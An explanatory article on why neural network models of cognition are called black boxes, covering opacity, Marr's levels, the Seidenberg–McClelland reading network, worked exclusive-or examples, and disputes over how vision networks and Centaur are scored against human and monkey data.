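# The black-box problem of neural networks as explanations of cognition, and attempts to make their learned features visible

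## What a neural network model of the mind is, and in what sense it is a black box

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such networks as models of the mind. They train a network on a task, such as recognising objects or predicting what people will choose, and compare its responses with those of human subjects. Sometimes the match is close, but the network's builders can usually print out every number inside it and still not explain how those numbers produce a given response, which is why neural networks are known as black boxes.

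Older cognitive models did not have this problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how, in the second half of the twentieth century, the first digital computers inspired cognitive scientists to write symbolic programs that solved problems. Their programmers could point to the rule behind a result. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to training. A large language model (a network trained to predict text) acquires its procedures through training rather than from a programmer, and these procedures have no obvious location in the network.

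### Units, weights and layers

A unit is one artificial neuron. It receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of the connection, which may be negative), adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, a single number that goes on to other units. One widely used function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Deep learning in business analytics and operations research* (2018) gives as max(0, x). It leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero.

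Take a unit with three inputs, the brightness of three neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let its weights be 2, 0 and −2, and its bias −0.5. If the pixels run from light to dark, with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is

(2 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.5) + (−2 × 0.1) − 0.5 = 1.1,

and the activation is 1.1. With the pixels reversed the total is −2.1, so the activation is 0. An even grey of 0.5 gives −0.5, and again an activation of 0. Of these three patterns, the unit responds only to the one that is lighter on the left. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, accordingly describe the weighted sum as a comparison between the incoming pattern and a reference pattern held in the weights. A feature is a property of the input, such as this light-to-dark edge, to which some part of a network responds.

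With three weights, anyone can read the feature from the numbers. This is much harder in a working network because the units form layers. Units in the first layer receive the input, units in the second receive the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. The layers in between are called hidden, and a network with more than one hidden layer is called deep. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) reports that networks that classify images nearly as well as people typically have ten or more hidden layers and over a million units. A weight in the eighth layer multiplies the activation of another unit, not the brightness of a pixel, so its contribution depends on all the layers below it.

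Networks for images usually rely on convolution, which applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Sliding the three weights above along a row of pixels with the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 gives the activations 0, 1.1, 1.1, 0, which show where the edge lies. Reusing the same filter reduces the number of weights the network needs and builds in the assumption that the same feature can appear anywhere in a picture. The units that apply one filter across the whole image make up a channel, and researchers who ask what "a unit" responds to often mean a whole channel.

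### Training

The weights usually start as small random numbers. Most commonly, a training program then shows the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, and computes an error. The program uses gradient descent to reduce this error, changing every weight slightly in the combination of directions that reduces it most steeply. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) explains that *backpropagation* is an efficient way to compute the derivative used in gradient descent, which is how fast the error changes with each weight.

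Suppose the edge unit should have given 2.0 for the light-to-dark pixels instead of 1.1, and the error is the square of the difference, 0.81. The derivative of the error with respect to the first weight is 2 × (1.1 − 2.0) × 0.9 = −1.62, so raising that weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 2 to about 2.16. The same rule moves the second weight from 0 to 0.09, the third from −2 to about −1.98, and the bias from −0.5 to −0.32. The unit now gives about 1.47 for the same pixels, and the squared error falls to about 0.28.

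Real training repeats such steps over many examples and adjusts all the weights together. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, say that networks typically have millions of weights and the largest have trillions, too many for anyone to monitor the process directly. No one decides that a particular unit should detect edges. If a unit does come to detect them, it is because doing so helped to reduce the error.

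### How a network serves as a model of cognition

Researchers have two main ways to create a network that might stand in for a human subject. They can train it on a task that people also perform, such as naming the object in a photograph, and see whether its behaviour is human-like. Or they can train it on recorded responses, so that it predicts which option a person will pick or how strongly a neuron will fire. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, discusses networks that neuroscientists fit to recordings of neurons. Neuroscientists choose these networks because they can approximate almost any relation between two sets of data, not because they resemble a brain.

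What a good match with human behavior shows depends somewhat on how the network was trained. If a network has learned only to name objects, its training contained no information about which mistakes people make, so human-like mistakes are informative. A network trained on human responses has been adjusted to match them, so the interesting test is whether the match holds for people, materials or situations that were not in its training.

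Storrs and Kriegeskorte argue that a network matching human performance on a task is only weak evidence that it processes information in a similar way. They say a good model should also predict which items people find hard, which they confuse, and how performance declines as the stimulus degrades. They cite a 2018 experiment in which convolutional networks predicted which categories of object monkeys and humans confused, but not which particular images caused the confusion. They also call for control models, because even an untrained network with random weights accounts for a small part of the activity in sensory areas of the brain.

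Many of the patterns in question are *cognitive effects*, which are reliable patterns, established by experiments, in how people perceive, remember, read or choose. A standard example is the Stroop effect, named after Stroop (1935), *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*. People are slow to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. According to Simply Psychology's *Stroop Effect Experiment in Psychology*, conflicting words added 47.0 seconds, or 74.3 per cent, to the time people needed to name the colours of plain squares, which implies a rise from about 63 seconds to about 110. By contrast, when 70 undergraduates read colour words aloud, mismatched ink slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, or 5.6 per cent, according to Simply Psychology's *Stroop Effect*.

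A model of the Stroop effect therefore has to reproduce an asymmetry, so a network that any conflict slowed equally would fail. The model also needs something that corresponds to time, which a plain feedforward network lacks because activation passes through it once from input to output. The modeller must either use a recurrent network, whose connections form loops so that its state changes over several steps, or add a rule that converts activations into seconds. There is a separate dispute about whether a network that passes such a test has explained the effect.

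### Three things that people call a black box

In ordinary usage, a black box is a system that turns inputs into outputs and whose inner workings are hidden. People call neural networks black boxes for at least three reasons, each of which would need a different remedy.

Some systems are black boxes because their inner workings are hidden from outsiders. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow. Ku and colleagues note that the weights and training data of many leading language models are also unavailable outside the companies that made them, so outside researchers can often study only the models' behaviour. Disclosure would remove this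 obstacle to understanding a system, but not necessarily others.

In other cases, the observer lacks the training to understand the model. A person who has never studied statistics may find a simple regression as mysterious as a deep network. Chirimuuta mentions the worry that people often use "black box" as a term of abuse for algorithms they lack the expertise to understand. She sets such cases aside by asking what a maximally well-informed human could understand.

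In the remaining case, experts have the whole system in front of them and still do not understand it, so neither disclosure nor teaching helps. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of a network that learns to recognise objects and can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code. Its developers understand the code, and after training they also have every weight and can inspect any activation. But they cannot explain how the network classifies an image as a cat or a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. In the sense that matters for models of the mind, a network is *opaque* when every weight is known but nobody can explain how the weights produce the behaviour.

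For this reason Chirimuuta holds that networks are not literally black boxes. Their builders know a great deal about their architecture and internal workings, but often don't know the exact route from input to output. Researchers have far better access to a network than to any brain. Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that a researcher can stop and restart a network, retrain it under other conditions, remove any combination of parts and put them back, or compute an image that strongly excites a chosen part, as Google's DeepDream program of 2015 does.

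*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives a more general, philosophical definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity that is not essential can end if X learns the missing elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and too numerous for any human to follow, but Buijsman and Durán apply the definition to machine learning.

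The definition is broad enough to cover outsiders without access, novices and baffled experts. Whether a network is opaque to an expert depends on what counts as relevant. If only the weights and the arithmetic mattered, a patient reader of the file could in principle know a small network completely, and it would not be opaque, even though the reader might have no idea what any of the numbers was for. Beisbart (2021) starts from a looser idea, that the workings of an opaque simulation are difficult to access, which seems to fit the expert's situation better.

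Lillicrap and Kording argue that complete information about a neural network is unhelpful because the network cannot easily be reduced to a short description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position in the board game Go. They suspect that visual recognition resembles Go, because the world has too many particulars for a short formula to capture. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions are not readable.

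There is some evidence that trained networks can be described more compactly. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) mentions work in which as many as 95 per cent of a model's weights could be guessed from the other 5 per cent, so trained networks contain a good deal of redundancy. But 5 per cent of a million weights is still 50,000 numbers, and a shorter list of weights does not by itself explain how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks.

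An opaque system can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods when they check the results with independent methods. But a psychologist who offers a network as a model of the mind usually wants more than reliable output, and so needs some idea of what understanding the network would involve.

### Three levels of understanding

The usual framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs analysis at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register and shows what a claim about a language network would look like at each one.

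| Level | Question | Cash register | Network that completes sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | It adds. | It completes sentences grammatically. |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries. | It finds the subject, determines its number (singular or plural), and picks a verb to match. |
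| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Mechanical parts or silicon circuits | A particular set of units encodes the subject's number. |

For a neural network, the computational level is the easiest place to start, because people wrote the training objective. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text. From this, Ku and colleagues describe a prediction that the models should do better when the right answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, showed this pattern. When asked how many letters a list contained, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. Researchers could predict the direction of that difference without examining the model's weights, but the prediction does not explain how the model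 counts.

At the level of implementation, researchers can inspect all of a network's weights and activations, at least if its makers have released it. But these don't by themselves reveal the procedure the network follows. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that, without some interpretation, the only "algorithm" one can name for a trained network is the forward pass, the whole run of arithmetic from input to output. That description is true of any network, so it doesn't distinguish a network that finds the subject of a sentence from one that relies on some cruder cue.

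Carefully studying a network's parts does not automatically reveal its procedure either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Earlier analyses had disagreed about how such networks do it. The paper found that circuits that looked different were versions of one abstract solution, which comparing the circuits alone had obscured. Modular addition is a tiny, exactly defined problem, though. For language models in general, *Understanding Large Language Models* judges that methods of explanation still lag far behind the goal of accounting for everything the models do.

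## Why reproducing an effect may not explain it

Psychologists were already debating whether opaque networks explain anything when a network might have only a thousand units. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that connectionist networks, as psychologists then called neural network models of the mind, are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. He was criticizing a network for pronouncing written words that Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) presented in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*.

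### The network that read aloud

English spelling is only partly regular. GAVE, SAVE and CAVE rhyme, but HAVE does not rhyme with them. Many earlier models of reading therefore assumed two mental procedures, one that applies pronunciation rules and one that looks up exceptions in a mental dictionary. Seidenberg and McClelland built a network with neither rules nor a dictionary to see whether a single learned procedure could pronounce both regular words and exceptions.

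The network had 400 units for spelling, 200 hidden units and 460 units for sound. Its input was a set of overlapping letter triples, so MAKE became _MA, MAK, AKE and KE_, where the underscore marks the edge of the word. Each triple activated about 20 spelling units, and each of those units also responded to many other triples, so no unit stood for a particular word. Backpropagation adjusted the weights over about 150,000 presentations drawn from a list of 2,897 one-syllable words. The most common word, THE, appeared about 230 times and the rarest words about 14 times.

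Skilled readers name common words faster than rare ones, and the network reproduced this frequency effect. The network passed activation through in a single sweep, so it produced no naming times to compare with people's. Seidenberg and McClelland instead used an error score, the sum of the squared errors of the sound units. After training, common words tended to have lower scores than rare ones. In most of the simulations, human naming times were about ten times the score plus a constant of 500 to 600 milliseconds. A word with a score of 8 should therefore take people about 40 milliseconds longer to name than a word with a score of 4.

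For 77 of the words, or 2.7 per cent, the network's output fitted another pronunciation better than the one in the training list. Fourteen of these were the kind of error children make, such as giving BROOCH the vowel of BROOM. In five other cases, the experimenters had typed the wrong pronunciation and the network's output fitted the right one. For example, they had given JAYS the wrong final sound, but training on words like DAYS outweighed the error.

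Seidenberg and McClelland attributed the frequency effect to training. Words that come up often have more influence on the weights, so the network pronounces them more precisely. But this reason would apply to almost any network that learns by reducing its error, and it does not show how the trained network turns the letters of a given word into sounds. They also said they were surprised that the error scores tracked naming times so well, because the scores depended on fairly arbitrary choices, such as the number of spelling units.

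McCloskey wanted an account of how the finished network worked, including which regularities of English its weights had captured and how these combined to produce a pronunciation. *What use are computational models of cognitive processes?* (Stafford, 2009) summarizes the charge that, without such an account, a network can match human performance and still add no information, because someone could have built a network to match any other pattern of data equally well.

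### The argument in premises

The complaint applies to much larger networks as well, and it helps to write it out as an argument:

1. To explain an effect is to say which properties of the system produce it.
2. Whoever trains a network knows its design, its training data and its weights, but not which of their properties produce the effect.
3. Reproducing the effect does not supply this knowledge, because networks that work differently can reproduce the same effect.

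Therefore, the trained network alone does not explain the effect.

The word "alone" matters, because the conclusion allows that a network together with a good analysis of it might explain a great deal. The effect to be explained occurs in people, and the network is only a model of them. Someone who wants to explain human reading with a network must therefore work out how the network reads and have grounds for thinking that people read in the same way. Much of the disagreement is about which of these tasks is the real obstacle.

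### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Different networks can reproduce the same effect, which is easy to check with exclusive-or, a rule for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. According to Faries and Raja's *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that adding a layer between input and output lets a network compute this rule. Two units in this hidden layer are enough, and they can compute the rule in more than one way.

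Network A has hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and its output is y = h1 − 2h2. Network B has hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and its output is y = h1 + h2.

| Input (x1, x2) | Correct output | A: h1, h2 | A: output | A without h2 | B: h1, h2 | B: output | B without h2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
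| (0, 1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2 (wrong) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A counts how many inputs are on. Its h1 is that count, and its h2 becomes active only when both inputs are on, which makes the output subtract 2 and cancel the count. Network B instead compares the two inputs. Its h1 is the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, its h2 is the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the output is the sum of h1 and h2.

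The four correct outputs alone don't distinguish the networks. But if h2 is removed, network A is wrong only on (1, 1), and network B is wrong only on (0, 1). The intact networks also differ on a new input, (0.5, 0.5), for which A gives 1 and B gives 0.

Behavioural tests cannot always determine which network one has, however many are run. Suppose network C has three hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1) and h3 = ReLU(x2), with the output y = 2h1 − h2 + h3. When both inputs are zero or positive, C gives the same output as B, |x1 − x2|. Yet removing h3 from C makes it wrong on both (0, 1) and (1, 1), while removing either hidden unit of B causes an error in only one of the four cases. No test that uses only the outputs for zero or positive inputs could reveal this internal difference.

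### Must an explanation say what produces the effect?

Radoslaw Cichy and Daniel Kaiser argued in *Deep Neural Networks as Scientific Models* (2019) that prediction and exploration are legitimate scientific uses of networks, alongside explanation. For example, a researcher with few hypotheses about some ability can look for patterns in a network's behaviour and then test whether people show them. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that reproducing an effect explains it, because a network can be useful for exploration without explaining anything.

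Stafford is stricter. He grants that building models sharpens researchers' intuitions and helps define problems, but thinks that only a contribution to explanation justifies building them. He counts prediction as such a contribution when it means working out what a theory implies. His example is a 1981 model by McClelland and David Rumelhart, who used it to predict how the surrounding word affects the recognition of a letter and later confirmed the predictions in experiments.

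Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs raise a more serious difficulty in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask "Why" Questions of Minds and Brains* (2023). They hold that an effect can be explained by the task for which evolution or training has optimised a system. For instance, people are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces. If networks trained to recognise faces have the same weakness, and networks of the same design trained only on other objects do not, then there is a reason why a face recogniser would have it, even if nobody can interpret the networks' weights.

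This widens the premise more than it refutes it. The training task is also a property of the system, in a broad sense, and the comparison between networks shows that it makes the difference. A single face network that shared the human weakness would show much less. The explanation also stays at Marr's computational level, giving a reason for the weakness but not the steps by which processing an upside-down face goes wrong. And it depends on human vision having been optimised for the same task, which needs evidence from outside the network.

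### How much do the builders know?

Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, made a version of the claim that a network's builders do not know what matters in it. In a traditional theory, he argued, the unobservable things the theory postulates are fairly closely connected to the observations it accounts for. A connectionist model postulates hundreds of units and connections that are far from any observation, and many of its features are optional. A modeller who used 180 hidden units instead of 200 would hardly think she had changed her theory of reading.

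Seidenberg had answered this kind of criticism in 1993. According to Goldsmith's *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), Seidenberg distinguished descriptive theories, which organise the data about a phenomenon and yield predictions, from explanatory theories, which rely on a small set of concepts that have independent support. For Seidenberg, the theory of reading consists of general principles of connectionist learning and facts about the domain, not the network's individual units. The reading network supported the broad claim that people can read without a mental dictionary or a separate procedure for exceptions. It also supported narrower claims, including a new link between a word's frequency and how consistently its spelling pattern maps to sound. Goldsmith agrees that the theory consists of such claims. He says that theories come from scientists, who state and defend them in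 articles and use models as tools for developing them.

This is a better answer to Green than to McCloskey. The network shows that a system could read aloud without a dictionary, but knowing that it lacks one doesn't explain how it reads.

Modellers have sometimes found out what produces an effect by changing the network and seeing what happens to the effect. Seidenberg and McClelland did a little of this. Changing the learning rate made little difference, while training with fewer hidden units gave output like that of many dyslexic readers. Goldsmith's main example is more thorough and concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that brain damage can cause. People with the disorder make both visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot", and errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog". In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice used a damaged network to explain why the two kinds of error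 occur together. In 1993 David Plaut and Shallice varied that network's architecture, its training procedure, the definition of its task and the way they evaluated its output. The pattern of errors hardly depended on any of these. In all the versions, familiar word meanings had become stable attractors, which are patterns of activity towards which a network settles from any similar pattern.

In this case the modellers named a property that plausibly produces the effect, and a reader can understand it without seeing the network's weights. But a property common to every version is still only a candidate explanation. A stricter test is to remove the property and see whether the effect disappears.

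Later work on the reading network followed a similar course. The network was worse than skilled readers at pronouncing made-up words. In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) developed new ways of coding letters and sounds, and networks that used them read made-up words as well as skilled readers while still coping with exceptions. So the coding scheme mattered a good deal, although it had looked like an optional detail. They also analysed a simpler system mathematically to clarify the relation between frequency and consistency. This partly met McCloskey's request, although the analysis does not apply directly to the trained networks.

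These methods may not carry over to networks with millions of units, such as the image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind. The builders of those networks have every weight and still cannot explain the result.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much the standard methods of neuroscience can reveal when the data are complete. They applied these methods to a simulated chip from an early home computer, treating three video games as its behaviours. They had the full wiring and could record every transistor. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose removal stopped only one of the games from starting. Such a transistor carries out some small step that the game needs, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is "for" that game. The analyses produced many patterns of this sort but did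 not recover the organisation that engineers know the chip to have.

The result supports the premise by showing that someone can have all the data and still not know what produces the behaviour. But a good explanation of the chip does exist, in terms of things like registers and instructions, and the methods failed to find it. For a trained network, nobody knows in advance whether a comparable explanation exists. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* takes an optimistic view, reviewing recent work suggesting that the internal mechanisms of deep networks can be described in the functional terms psychologists use. If that is right, the premise is true of many networks today but not inherently true of neural networks.

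### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

Researchers who compare networks with brains commonly infer similar workings from similar behaviour. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) reconstruct the argument in three steps: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what humans do; this model correlates with one of these; therefore, this model does what humans do.

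The conclusion follows from the two statements before it, so the error must be in one of them. Guest and Martin reject the conditional. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Networks A and B are a small example, since their outputs on the four cases correlate perfectly.

Guest and Martin add that researchers do not really believe the conditional either. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that a model which does not do what humans do will not correlate with human data. Yet networks that can agree well with people on ordinary photographs also mislabel adversarial images, some of which are photographs with changes too slight for people to notice. For example, a network may label an obvious panda as a gibbon. When researchers meet such failures, they usually propose changing the network or its training, and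 they keep using the conditional when it gives a welcome result.

If a model does what humans do, it should correlate with human data. But concluding from the correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like seeing a wet street and concluding that it must have rained. A failure to correlate, on the other hand, is good evidence against the model. The inference from prediction to mechanism is also in dispute for deep networks of vision and for Centaur, a language model trained further on records of human choices.

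A defender might reply that scientists rarely mean such arguments as deductions, and Guest and Martin themselves say that they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. A good match can make a shared mechanism more likely without proving it, but only if other mechanisms would probably have failed the test. Suppose a psychologist thinks it equally likely that a child solves exclusive-or by counting, like network A, or by comparing, like network B. The child gets all four cases right. Both mechanisms were certain to produce this result, so they remain equally likely. A test on which they give different answers, such as the input (0.5, 0.5), could shift the odds a long way.

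Stafford lists what a model can establish even when it does not show what actually happens in people. It can show that certain ingredients are sufficient for an effect, as Ralph Linsker did in 1988 when he found that a simple learning rule can produce cells that respond like those in the visual system. A model can also show that a known effect could come from a known process that nobody had thought was a plausible cause. Stafford calls this a kind of existence proof, and his example is Plaut and Shallice's work on deep dyslexia.

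A model can also show that a set of ingredients is not enough to produce an effect. Stafford retells the apocryphal story that Minsky set a graduate student the problem of vision as a summer project. Researchers realised how far the known methods fell short only after a generation of attempts to build seeing machines. Modellers aim for such results less often, although Guest and Martin argue that the logic is soundest when a model fails.

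In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that when a model fails to give understanding, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity, the usual explanation. The exclusive-or networks partly support her view. Nothing about A or B is opaque, but their weights don't show which one resembles the child, so deciding that requires evidence about the child.

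A network's opacity may be a problem, because a researcher needs some idea of how the network works to look for evidence that people work the same way. She can do without one if her claim is only about the task, as with upside-down faces, but she has to find out what the steps between input and output are if her claim is about them.

### The dispute over prediction and understanding

If opaque networks predict best and simple models are easiest to understand, scientists may have to choose between prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists already face this trade-off when they model the functions that neurons compute, such as the relation between a picture and the response of a neuron in the visual system.

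She takes her standard of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. The traditional, roughly linear model of a visual neuron easily meets this standard, because anyone who knows the model can predict that more light in the region that excites the neuron will increase its response. An oracle that gave correct answers and nothing more would not meet it.

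One of Chirimuuta's cases concerns the motor cortex, which controls movement. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues estimated the direction of an arm movement by adding up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by how much the neuron fired. The method makes false assumptions but is easy to understand. In 2012 David Sussillo and colleagues used a recurrent network for a similar purpose, which was accurate but much harder to understand. Chirimuuta says that simple models for a time predicted surprisingly well, at least under restricted laboratory conditions, so neuroscientists could pursue prediction and understanding together. Deep networks predict well but are hard to understand, so the two goals now conflict. She argues that even if someone wrote out a trained network's equations, they would be much harder to understand than the old ones because they would be nonlinear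 and have far more terms.

The philosophers Ezequiel López-Rubio and Emanuele Ratti go further, claiming that as predictive performance increases, the possibility of a mechanistic explanation "necessarily decreases" (quoted in Crook and Kästner, *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*).

Crook and Kästner think that such arguments confuse how easily a scientist can understand a model with how much the model helps her understand the phenomenon. They grant that the models that predict best may be harder to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and they might learn more about it from a complex model that someone has interpreted than from a simple one. On their account, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she can make rough predictions about it, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe how one would. Her understanding can draw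 on many sources, so no single model has to be simple enough to provide all of it.

Training a network does not by itself provide an explanation, but Crook and Kästner expect later analysis to provide one in many cases. Chirimuuta argues that this explanation may be too complicated to be useful. The attractors in the dyslexia networks support Crook and Kästner, because there a complicated system yielded an idea that people can reason with. But other networks may not yield such an idea, and Crook and Kästner's claim holds only where interpretation is feasible. Some researchers avoid the problem by training networks small enough for people to interpret.

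### Networks without a theory of cognition

Faries and Raja attribute the black-box problem to how cognitive scientists use neural networks, rather than to the networks themselves. Deep networks come from engineering, where a system that predicts forest fires is valuable even if nobody understands how it works. Cognitive scientists who adopt such a network as a model of the mind need to understand how it reaches its result, because that is part of what they want to explain.

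The dominant theory in cognitive science holds that the mind computes with internal representations. To apply it to a deep network, researchers would have to identify which computation the network carries out, which groups of units perform which steps, and what those groups represent. Faries and Raja think these questions seem unanswerable for deep networks. This leaves researchers in what Faries and Raja call a "theory desert", where they must choose between a powerful device with no theory behind it and a theory that cannot explain it. Faries and Raja propose turning to ecological psychology, which explains perception by the information available in the environment to an active animal, without internal representations.

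Green had instead suggested that connectionists use only units, connections and rules known to be true of neurons, so that a network would be a literal model of the brain. Goldsmith replied that connectionist explanations belong to Marr's algorithmic level. They can draw on what neuroscientists know, but they need not copy neurons any more than the older symbolic programs did.

The reading network suggests that a missing theory is at most part of the problem. Seidenberg and McClelland were taking part in a well-developed dispute about whether reading needs one procedure or two, but McCloskey still found their network uninformative. Because of the dispute, researchers did know which results would matter, including the network's trouble with made-up words. With a better theory of cognition, they might similarly know what to look for in a deep network, but they would still need a way to find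 it among the units.

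## Networks that predict people well: the disputes over vision models and Centaur

The most detailed arguments about prediction and explanation concern two kinds of network. Networks that recognise objects in photographs predict activity in the visual parts of the brain without having been trained on brain recordings. Centaur, a language model from 2025, predicts the choices people make in psychology experiments and was trained on such choices. The disputes have gone in similar directions despite this difference in training.

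### How researchers score vision networks

Many of the scores come from Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that combines several measures of how well a network predicts behaviour and brain activity. For one of these measures, neural predictivity, researchers show the same pictures to a macaque monkey and a network, record how strongly the monkey's neurons fire, and use linear regression to predict each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Neuroscientists call a model that predicts brain responses from a stimulus an encoding model.

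Other studies use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between patterns of neural firing with the distances between a network's activation patterns. Suppose a monkey's neurons respond to a dog and a cat in nearly the same way, so the distance between those two patterns is 1, while the distance from cat to car is 4 and from dog to car is 5. If the network's corresponding distances are 10, 40 and 50, the two lists correlate perfectly and the network gets the highest possible score.

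To compare behaviour, researchers check whether networks and people misclassify the same pictures. They have to correct for chance, because a person and a network that are both usually right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each classifies 90 per cent of the pictures correctly and they make their mistakes independently, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their chance agreement is 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. In this example, kappa would be 0 if they agreed on 82 per cent of the pictures and 0.5 if they agreed on 91 per cent.

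The correction makes a large difference. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Robert Geirhos and others applied the correction in 2020, they found agreement close to chance, even for CORnet-S, which had one of the highest behavioural scores on the leaderboard. Agreement was higher for later networks trained on far more data, such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million images. But for pictures reduced to their edges, which people can readily identify, agreement was still only 0.17 for the ten networks at the top of the leaderboard.

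The brain scores also have weaknesses. For the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the leaderboard relied on five studies with a total of three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. It had two benchmarks for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and networks' scores on them correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on one benchmark, with a score of 0.783, and outside the top 110 on the other, with 0.245. Averaging the two scores would not show much about how well that network models V1.

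### Why a high score may not test a hypothesis

Bowers and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even with plenty of good data. They distinguish prediction-based experiments, which measure how well a network predicts responses to a varied set of pictures, from controlled experiments, which change one property of the pictures to find out whether it matters. A leaderboard can turn a controlled experiment into a prediction-based one. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues ran controlled experiments, such as comparing photographs with line drawings, to find out how networks classify objects. Brain-Score used their data but averaged over the conditions, so its score cannot show whether a network relies on shape.

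A network can also score well by using something that the brain ignores. In 2020 Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added to each photograph a single pixel whose position indicated the category. Networks learned to use the pixel and disregard the photograph, even when people could hardly see the pixel.

Such a network might do well on RSA. Suppose every picture of a dog had a patch of pixels at position 0 along the bottom edge, every picture of a cat had one at position 1, and every picture of a car had one at position 5. The distances between the patches would be 1, 4 and 5, the same as the monkey's distances in the example above, so a network that responded only to the patch could get a perfect score. Marin Dujmović and colleagues did something similar in 2022 with real recordings from macaques. With some placements of the patches, a network that had learned to use them matched the RSA score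 of networks trained on ordinary photographs.

This shows that a high score is possible without similar processing, but not that it is common. The experimenters chose the positions of the patches to fit the monkeys' responses, which nobody does with ordinary photographs. But ordinary photographs contain confounds too. For example, elephants share both a shape and a skin texture, so a network that used only texture might well predict neurons that respond to shape.

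### Experiments in which networks and people differ

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture by making pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call this picture a cat, but a network trained on natural photographs classified it as an elephant with 63.9 per cent confidence. Its top three answers, which together accounted for 99.9 per cent of its confidence, did not include "cat". *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a similar experiment with 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, each filled with the texture of something else.

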